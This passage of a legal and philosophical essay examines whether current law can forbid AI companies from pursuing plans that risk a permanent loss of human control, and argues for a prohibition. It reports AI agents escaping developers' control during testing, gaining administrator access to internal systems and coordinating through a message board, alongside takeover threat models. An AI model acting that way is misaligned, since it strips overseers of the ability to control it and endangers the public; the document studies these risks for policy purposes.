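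Nolan's article is mainly about "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories say the world now lacks the means to slow automated AI development deliberately, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask any company to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

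The statement also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. The statement is therefore good evidence that senior people know they may soon start something nobody can slow down, but weaker evidence that they expect a loss of control.

### The measurements of November 2026

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, then tested whether AI was speeding up AI research. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted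 for about 80% of the current acceleration (Ben Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The tests mostly used tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other developers.

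On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Nicholas Zinner, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), explains that a company can meet this threshold in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic's newest model does not seem close to doing. Or it can "observe or expect" two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

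The threshold measures speed, so meeting it does not mean anyone has lost control. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

Another passage in the filing may matter more to a lawyer. Zinner compared three versions of the filing and found that in October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In November it added that this had already happened. A company that continues despite knowing it may notice the danger too late has the awareness of risk that recklessness requires.

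### Whose state of mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so courts need rules for deciding whose knowledge and intentions to treat as the company's. American federal courts use a broad rule that makes a company criminally liable for crimes an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule covers junior staff, and even staff who disobey instructions.

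English courts have traditionally considered only the few people who direct a company. In 1971 the House of Lords decided that Tesco was not responsible for the carelessness of a shop manager who failed to notice that the store had run out of cut-price washing powder, because the manager was not part of the company's "directing mind". This makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose directors do more of the work themselves. In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for fraud and other economic crimes committed by their senior managers, and in 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to crimes in general.

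Under Australia's federal criminal code, a prosecutor can also prove a company's intention or recklessness by showing that its culture, including its policies and usual practices, encouraged or tolerated the offence. This rule would suit a case in which an AI company's directors call for safety but its deadlines and bonuses encourage staff to ignore them.

These differences would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where one team saw agents using a message board weeks before the managers who dealt with a related problem understood what it was. In 1987 an American appeals court held that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know, which would count the team's discovery as OpenAI's. An English court applying the Tesco rule probably would not. Other American courts have rightly been reluctant to infer guilty intent by combining facts that different people knew separately, since a company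 where nobody connected the facts looks more negligent than reckless.

Public statements by senior people avoid this difficulty. When Amodei signs "Pacing the Frontier", hardly any court would doubt that Anthropic knows what it says. But treating every researcher's personal estimate as the company's own view would be unfair to companies that employ people to assess risks. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave such an estimate in public in 2026 and added that the risk from current models was low, a caveat that most headlines dropped, according to The State of AI.

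Company E raises the opposite problem. Its executives clearly direct it, but if they want to rule for their own sake, an American court might find that they were not acting for the company's benefit at all. The executives would then be the obvious defendants.

Automation could gradually make all of these rules less useful. Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of its development work. If AI systems decide which experiments to run and nobody follows their reasons, fewer people will have knowledge that can be attributed to the company. A statute could therefore require a named person to understand and approve each major step.

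### Reaching a plan before it succeeds

A prohibition has to apply before control is lost, so it must cover unfinished plans. Criminal law already has ways to do this, and the best known is the law of attempt. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can come very late in a plan. In a 1991 case, police arrested a man with an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office, and the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in. The Model Penal Code requires only a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's purpose, which would probably have been enough to convict him.

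Starting the main training run for a banned superintelligence would probably count as an attempt under either test. It is less clear whether renting computers or hiring researchers would count, because companies do both for many lawful purposes. Under the Model Penal Code, renting computers could count if a published plan showed what they were for.

A charge of attempt also normally requires intention, even when the completed crime does not. A driver who races through a crowded street and hits nobody has not attempted to kill anyone. So if the forbidden result is loss of control, the law of attempt covers Company A, and also Company E if its plans extend to all of humanity. It does not cover B, C or D, which do not want that result. If the forbidden result is superintelligence, B is attempting it from the day it starts training. C is too if its automated research is meant to produce superintelligence,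 but not if it only wants a better product than its rivals have.

Some offences begin even earlier. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The prosecution must prove that the person intended to commit such an act or help someone else commit one. Otherwise, buying fertiliser or looking at a map could be a serious crime. Conspiracy can also apply at the planning stage, when two or more people agree to commit a crime, although some American statutes also require one of them to take a step towards committing it.

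Lawmakers can also make an early step a crime. Sanders and Casar's bill punishes attempts, but it also forbids anyone to develop or fund a system with certain precursor traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. According to Reason, its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Company C could then commit the full offence without building a superintelligence or intending to. This lets the authorities act earlier, but it punishes a company for a capability that might never lead to the disaster the law is meant to prevent.

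### Whether a warning shows recklessness or care

Several people building these systems have warned about them. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

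A prosecutor could cite such warnings as proof that the companies knew what they were doing, and the defence could cite them as proof that the companies took the danger seriously. A landlord who reports a crack in a wall has been careful if he then moves the tenants out, but if he leaves them there and keeps collecting rent, he is worse than a landlord who never noticed the crack. A warning shows only that a company knew of the danger, so a court has to look at what the company did next.

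Some warnings are also weak evidence of what a company believes. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company admits in it that its safeguards are incomplete (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). But American companies must disclose important risks to investors, and their lawyers tend to list everything they can think of. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. Amodei's essay is better evidence, because nobody required Amodei to write it.

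Companies may respond to prosecutions by writing less down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but added in the private version that it had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. If companies are already less forthcoming in public than in private, the threat of prison could make them less forthcoming in private too. Company B's lawyers would tell it to delete the 5% figure, which would put it in the same position as Company C.

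Other areas of law have faced the same problem. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly so that owners are not afraid to make repairs. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally cannot use those reports to punish them unless they concern a crime or an accident.

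A law on AI could protect safety reports in the same way while still punishing what the company did. It could also require every developer above a certain size to estimate the risk and report it to a regulator, and it could define recklessness by what a reasonable developer would have known. Company C would then gain nothing by refusing to estimate the risk, and Company B would have no reason to hide its estimate.

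## What the law already forbids

Of the five companies, only E has a plan that is clearly a crime today. Under American federal law, two or more people who agree to overthrow the government by force commit seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Most countries have a similar offence. But E's executives might be able to take over a state without force, and so without committing this crime, by using AI to win elections, buy up newspapers and make the civil service depend on them.

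To charge any of the other four, a prosecutor would have to stretch a more general law.

### Crimes of endangerment

A person commits an endangerment offence by creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code, whose definition of a person can include a corporation, has a general endangerment offence, reckless endangerment. It covers anyone who recklessly does something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

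Company B seems to fit, because it puts the chance of failure at 5% and failure could kill people. But a model that is still in training, on computers with no outside connection, may not endanger anyone yet. The risk also has to be so unjustified that taking it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The law tolerates some deadly risks, such as driving a car or building a bridge. B would point out that its rivals take the same risk and that no regulator has told any of them to stop. To convict, a jury would have to decide that the main business of an industry is a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

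The Code also has an offence of "risking catastrophe", in section 220.2, which applies to anyone who recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe using fire, explosives or other dangerous means, including floods, poison gas and radioactive material. Someone who recklessly causes a catastrophe faces up to five years in prison, but someone who only risks one faces at most a year. That difference makes sense if a court can impose the longer sentence afterwards. The penalties are a poor match for a permanent loss of control because a court might not be able to do so.

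Pennsylvania treats the risk more seriously. Risking a catastrophe there is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison (FindLaw, *Causing or risking catastrophe*, 2025). In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (ELR, 1985), the court upheld the convictions of defendants who had discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. Risking a catastrophe is probably the existing crime closest to what Company B is doing. The defendants released something dangerous that they could no longer control, and the offence did not require anyone to fall ill.

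AI is not on the Code's list, although the list ends with any other means of causing widespread injury or damage. Courts usually read such a general phrase as covering only things similar to the specific items before it, which here are physical forces and substances. The Maine Legislature's version, *Causing a catastrophe*, refers to a "force or substance" and applies only once a catastrophe has happened. A prosecutor might still be able to use the offence if an AI system was likely to cause a flood by opening a dam, since floods are on the list. The offence would not apply if the AI was likely to take over the banking system without hurting anyone.

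England's nearest equivalent is public nuisance, which Parliament made a statutory offence in 2022, largely with disruptive protests in mind. A person commits it by intentionally or recklessly causing serious harm to the public, or creating a risk of it, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The offence isn't limited to particular means, so it could cover the use of AI. Serious harm includes death, injury, damage to property, and serious distress, annoyance or inconvenience, but not the loss of self-government. Company B could therefore be guilty if its plan risked one of the listed harms, but not if it risked only a permanent loss of human control that caused none of them. It could also raise the defence of reasonable excuse.

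None of these offences fits Company D, whose loan software endangers nobody's life and adds very little to anyone's loss of influence. Company A also has a good defence if it expects its AI successors to treat people well, because it can then say that it is not risking injury or damage.

Ordinary crimes are also hard to prosecute when an AI agent carries them out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap", in which the agent has no guilty mind in law, the user never asked for a crime, and the developer could not have predicted one. Hacking offences, for example, usually require proof that somebody intended the break-in. Krook proposes making developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

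### Banning a weapon before anyone uses it

Legislatures sometimes ban an entire pursuit before it has hurt anyone. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime for a private person to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. A 1989 statute forbids anyone to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It does not cover medical or protective research.

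A ban on superintelligence that copied the 1989 statute would depend on the developer's purpose, so it would not cover Company B, which hopes to cure diseases. The 2004 smallpox statute is a better model because it applies regardless of purpose. Anyone who makes or possesses the virus without government authority faces at least 25 years in prison, even a scientist who grows it to develop a vaccine.

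The smallpox ban is workable partly because a laboratory test can show whether someone has broken it. The statute covers any derivative of the main strain that shares more than 85% of its genetic sequence with smallpox. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are also easy to recognise, and governments can track the enriched uranium or plutonium they require because few people have a legitimate use for either. The chips needed for advanced AI are also scarce, but many companies use them for harmless work.

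These bans also had few opponents with money at stake, because there was never much of a private market for atomic bombs or smallpox. Investors have put enormous sums into AI. The American government exempted itself from the nuclear ban. A similar exemption for superintelligence would stop companies from building it but leave officials free to do so. That would do little to prevent a small group from seizing power.

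### Suing after the harm

People who cannot get a company prosecuted may be able to sue it. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused them harm. Company D would win easily on the last point, and Company B would also win if someone sued before its system had harmed them.

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A company that admits it cannot reliably control its own system is close to admitting that reasonable care is not enough. Courts have not settled whether AI development belongs in this category, and a claimant would still need to have suffered harm.

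The threat of being sued can make a company careful, but the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that this can fail when the harm would exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 5% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 trillion, but the company expects to pay at most $50 billion, which is 5% of its own value. If it could eliminate the risk for $200 billion, society should want it to, but the company would expect to save money by taking the risk.

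The threat also fails if the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or nobody can trace it. Company D benefits from both. After a permanent loss of human control, there might be no working court left, and the $50 billion would shrink to nothing. Shavell also argued in favour of liability that companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do. That is true of AI developers, but knowing about a risk does not help much if the company has no financial reason to reduce it.

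In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make companies pay in advance for harm that nobody could collect on later. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been disasters. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a one in ten chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If a court would award $100 billion for the near miss, the company would expect to pay $10 billion, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

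But $100 billion is 10,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation and might still face a constitutional challenge. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. A more basic problem is that the scheme applies only after a near miss, and an AI system capable enough to take control might avoid doing anything alarming until it could succeed.

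### Stopping a danger in advance

Courts can also order a company to stop. To get a temporary order from an American federal court, a claimant has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Losing control of the future would be irreparable, but a 5% chance of it would not make it likely. In 2010 an appeals court rejected a suit by two men who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

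State attorneys general have an advantage because they can sue on behalf of the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so on 16 November 2026, asking a court in San Francisco to make OpenAI stop its risky testing. He sued under the state's public nuisance law, which is separate from the English offence, and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and misleading business practices.

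The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

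Public nuisance is a flexible claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that former makers of lead paint had to pay to remove it from people's homes, decades after they sold it. Other courts have interpreted public nuisance more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a similar claim over opioids because it thought the legislature should decide such things.

If California wins, a judge could require OpenAI to test its models more safely. That might slow OpenAI down but would not make it illegal to pursue superintelligence. The complaint quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This helps show why the case is urgent, but the state's claims are about how OpenAI tests its models and what it has told the public.

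Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. That case is mainly about harm to people who use ChatGPT. Both suits could make AI companies more careful, but the judge in either case would only have to consider harm that has already happened.

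### What company law allows

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, people can form a company for any lawful purpose. Building AI successors to humanity is currently lawful, so Company A could list this as its purpose in its founding documents.

Directors have a lot of freedom in how they pursue that purpose. If Company B's board decides after careful discussion that a 5% risk is worth taking, a Delaware court will normally not second-guess it. Shareholders can sue over harm to the company, but the rest of humanity cannot. The law also doesn't force the board to take the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects.

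Directors may not, however, knowingly break the law to make money. A Delaware judge wrote in 2011 that the state "does not charter law breakers". A company can promise not to make its directors pay for honest carelessness, but that promise cannot cover knowingly breaking the law. If building superintelligence were banned, B's board could no longer treat the project as a business decision, and any director who voted for it might have to compensate the company personally.

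A state can also have a company dissolved. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, and British ministers can ask a court to wind one up in the public interest. Courts are reluctant to do this. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, even though the state accused the group's leaders of spending millions of dollars of its money on themselves. A court seems very unlikely to dissolve an AI company for pursuing a lawful plan, although it might if the company kept defying a ban.

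### Laws written for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that deal with the risk of losing control of advanced AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

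| Law | Wording on loss of control | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents |

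AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California statute, which treats evading control as a "catastrophic risk" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes gradual disempowerment, which does not happen in a single incident, and a takeover that causes no deaths, injuries or property damage.

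The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Companies have to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so it may not have been reportable on that ground. However, another provision covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires the larger ones to follow their own published safety plans. A company whose plan promises a pause at a certain point therefore breaks the law if it carries on. But the statute does not require the plan to contain such a promise, and a company can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any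 company required to follow its plan, because the requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version with rules on transparency and reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the safety plans the act requires are now identical to California's. Its penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50.

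Both states list conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The comparison is necessary because AI agents have no legal personhood, as Kolt (2026) explains in *Superintelligence and Law*. The state cannot prosecute an AI agent that does what a statute forbids.

The EU comes closest to a prohibition. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but not building superintelligence. Under the code of practice, developers agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the four risks they must always consider. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

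Even so, each company chooses its own standard of acceptable risk. Company B could decide that 5% was acceptable, and the Commission would then have to argue that it was not. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, although the Act still applies to Meta. The Act also mostly does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. Company C might automate its research with a model that it never sold.

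Under all three laws, a developer can aim to build superintelligence if it follows the procedures. Several bills before Congress would require developers to get permission first.

### Whether states have a duty to act

International law may already require states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They combine the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone action against a serious and possibly irreversible harm, with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On their view, the duty applies even though most experts who worry about extinction do not think it is likely.

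The argument is weakest on the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law, which would bind every state, but they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content. The United States has long resisted treating it as binding. Their argument gained some support in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. But scientists have measured climate change for decades and agree that it is dangerous, while there is no comparable agreement about AI.

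The right to life is also a better basis for preventing extinction than for preventing a permanent loss of control. If AI systems ruled over people who lived long and healthy lives, nobody's right to life would be violated. A lawyer could turn instead to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Britain and the United States have ratified. It gives peoples a right to determine their own political status and citizens a right to take part in public affairs, and people who had permanently lost control of their future could do neither.

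Even if the duty exists, it binds states rather than companies. OpenAI would not break international law by building superintelligence, though the United States might by allowing the company to build it. American courts would not enforce the duty, because the Senate ratified the covenant on the understanding that nobody could rely on it in court without further legislation. Governments could also choose how to reduce the risk, so they could meet the duty with licences or strict safety rules instead of a ban.

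## The argument for a prohibition

Existing law leaves Companies A to D largely free to carry on, so anyone who wants to stop them has to make the case for a new law. The main argument is about risk:

1. A permanent loss of human control would gravely harm or wrong almost everyone, including people not yet born.
2. Some companies' plans carry a real chance of causing it.
3. The people exposed to that chance have not agreed to it, and nobody could compensate them.
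4. A company gains a lot if its plan succeeds and bears little of the loss if it fails, so it will take more risk than is justified.
5. Rules that apply only after the harm cannot work.

Therefore, the law should forbid such plans in advance.

A second argument is that no private company has the authority to make this choice for everyone else, even if the results would be good.

### What people would lose

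Premise 1 needs little defence if people lose control through extinction or a cruel dictatorship. It is harder to defend if people are healthy, rich and free to spend their days as they like, and have lost only the power to overrule the AI they live under.

Even under a kind AI, people who had lost control would be without a safeguard, because their welfare would depend on the AI staying kind and being right about what is good for them. They would be like a tenant with a generous landlord and no lease, who lives as comfortably as a tenant with a lease until the landlord changes his mind.

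The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that dependence is bad in itself. On this view, a slave with an indulgent master is still unfree, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it. People under colonial rule often felt the same. Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in what is now Ghana had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity."

But many people have no self-government to lose. A North Korean might gladly swap the present government for a benevolent AI. The best reply is that dictatorships end, so that person's grandchildren may get to vote, but a permanent loss of control would take that chance away from everyone's grandchildren. Still, someone who cares only about how well people live can consistently deny that people under a benevolent AI have lost anything. Premise 1 is much easier to defend for the bad outcomes, and for outcomes that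 look good at first and turn bad when nobody can correct them.

The claim about people not yet born raises a puzzle that Derek Parfit made famous. Losing control would change who meets whom, and so which children are born. It is odd to say that the loss made those children worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. But it may be possible to wrong people without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a slaveholder pays them for a child to enslave. They have surely wronged the child, even though the child would not exist without the deal.

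The argument does not need to appeal to future generations. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has come to see that appeal as an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

### Whether the chance is real

Some of the best support for premise 2 comes from the companies. In a post that LabourList quotes, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said it was obvious that nobody should deploy them "without being able to robustly align and control them". It added that aligning and controlling them would take more technical work.

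In Nautilus, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt go further, arguing that nobody could ever control a superintelligence that improves itself. They say that people would have to explain and predict its choices and check that they had done so correctly. But people could predict exactly what it would do only if they were as intelligent as it was. This standard is too strict, because people can control something without predicting exactly what it will do. The owner of a football club, for example, can sell a striker without being able to predict what he will do on the pitch. Premise 2 needs only a real chance of losing control, however, and this objection does not show that control is likely to work.

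A better objection is that a ban would rest on guesswork, because nobody has measured the risk. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, treats that lack of measurement as a reason for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely before going ahead. Nobody has done anything similar for superintelligence. Häggström points out that even the physicists' report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had a similar caveat. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but wanted more research.

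Neither project destroyed the world, but that does not show that the people in charge knew enough when they made the decision. A company that cannot measure a danger has no grounds for assuming it is small. Häggström would require developers to show that the danger is small before they release a system.

### Imposing risk without consent

In Häggström's main example, a taxi driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, "Shall we try and jump it?" The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. The potential benefits and harms were both vastly greater than in the taxi, nobody knew the odds, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he might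 be putting at risk.

The example is slightly unfair to Altman, because five minutes is a trivial gain. If the passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, jumping might be sensible, but the passenger should still be the one who decides.

One objection to requiring consent is that people routinely impose risks on one another without asking. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000, including many pedestrians. Planes occasionally crash into houses. If everyone affected had to agree, a single objector could stop any road or airport. Häggström takes this point from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that giving everyone a veto would forbid every project that affects many people, but that anything less should not be called informed consent.

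Risk without consent is therefore sometimes acceptable, and philosophers and lawyers have tried to work out when. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, suggested in 1972 that it depends on whether the risks are reciprocal. Drivers expose one another to about the same danger, so none of them has much cause for complaint. A company that blasts rock next to a village exposes the villagers to far more danger than they create for it, and owes them compensation if the blasting harms them. Hansson proposed in 2003 that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. Someone who never drives still benefits from road traffic, for example, because their food arrives by lorry and they may one day need an ambulance.

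Building superintelligence fails Fletcher's test because a farmer in Bangladesh poses no danger to OpenAI. It might do better on Hansson's test, because the farmer could gain more from cheap medicine than most Californians would. But Hansson requires a system that shares the benefits and limits the risks, and no such system exists for superintelligence. AI companies still largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, whereas drivers have their speed limits set and their driving tests marked by others.

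Road accidents also leave survivors who can learn from them. After a century of better cars, roads and laws, the US death rate per mile travelled is more than 90% lower than in the early 1920s. Nobody could improve the rules in this way after a permanent loss of control.

A court can order an airline to compensate a family whose house its plane has hit, but after a permanent loss of human control, there might be no court to order the company responsible to pay. Paying every person on Earth even $1,000 in advance would cost about $8 trillion, which is more than any AI developer could pay. Even if a company could pay, people who would rather keep control could not stop the plan by returning the money.

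Premise 3 therefore stands, but the consent it requires has to be collective. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion, and thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood the subject. The American midterms of November 2026 did not meet those conditions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major races, but voters can reject a data centre without taking any view on superintelligence.

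### A company with little to lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a plan that would earn it another $2 trillion if it succeeds. The world as a whole, including the company, would gain $20 trillion. If the plan fails, the world loses $1,000 trillion, about ten years of its output, but the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth.

Let p be the chance of failure. The company comes out ahead on average if 2(1 − p) is greater than p, which is true when p is below two-thirds. The world comes out ahead on average only if 20(1 − p) is greater than 1,000p, which requires p to be below about 2%.

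| | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 67% |
| The world | $20 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 2% |

If the risk is between 2% and 67%, the company has a financial reason to go ahead with a plan that is bad for the world. Company B's estimate of 5% is in that range. These figures are invented, and any price for a permanent loss of control is somewhat arbitrary, but a higher price would widen the gap.

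A company takes too much risk whenever its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. This can happen even when the company receives only a small part of the benefits of its work. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created, which suggests that companies usually take too little risk. But if this company kept 2% of the $20 trillion, or $0.4 trillion, and bore 0.1% of the loss, it would still accept any risk below about 29%.

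It is harder to explain why executives would accept the risk, because they would lose control of their future along with everyone else. Häggström suggests several reasons, including short-term incentives, overconfidence, and the belief that humanity will be better off if their own company builds the technology first. Another is the belief that someone else will build it anyway. If a rival is about to take the same risk, an executive who holds back gives up the profits and is hardly any safer.

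Premise 4 can therefore be true even if executives are neither greedy nor stupid. According to Hansard (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Someone in that position might welcome a law that stopped every company at once. But as Häggström points out, explaining people's behavior does not excuse it.

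### Why the law would have to act first

Premise 5 is the least controversial, since compensation and punishment both need a working court after the harm. The British government's policy is to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. In the same debate in the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that this approach could not work for superintelligence, because once a system surpassed humans in every domain, people would already have lost the ability to control it. Yampolskiy and Hunt similarly argue that people could not rely on switching it off, because there could be copies in many places and a superintelligence would have thought of every way they might unplug it.

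The danger might come in stages, with smaller failures first, as at OpenAI in July 2026. Lawmakers could then wait for warnings before acting. But a law passed in response to a warning would still come before control is lost, so the disagreement is about how early to act. Waiting is reasonable only if the warnings come in time and people understand them, and some of OpenAI's managers did not understand the warnings they had.

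However, the five premises do not quite establish the conclusion. They show that the law must act in advance, but requiring a licence would also do that. If a company could prove that its plan was safe, premise 2 would be false for that plan and the argument would give no reason to forbid it. The argument therefore supports a ban that lasts only as long as the danger, not the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. It applies to B and C, whose plans might each cause a disaster, but hardly at all to D, whose software makes little difference on its own.

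### A company certain to succeed

A sixth hypothetical company, F, has a superintelligence that is certain to end poverty and most diseases and then govern the world well for ever, without ill-treating anyone. Nobody will be able to overrule it. The argument from risk is weak against F, especially for someone who cares only about how well people live.

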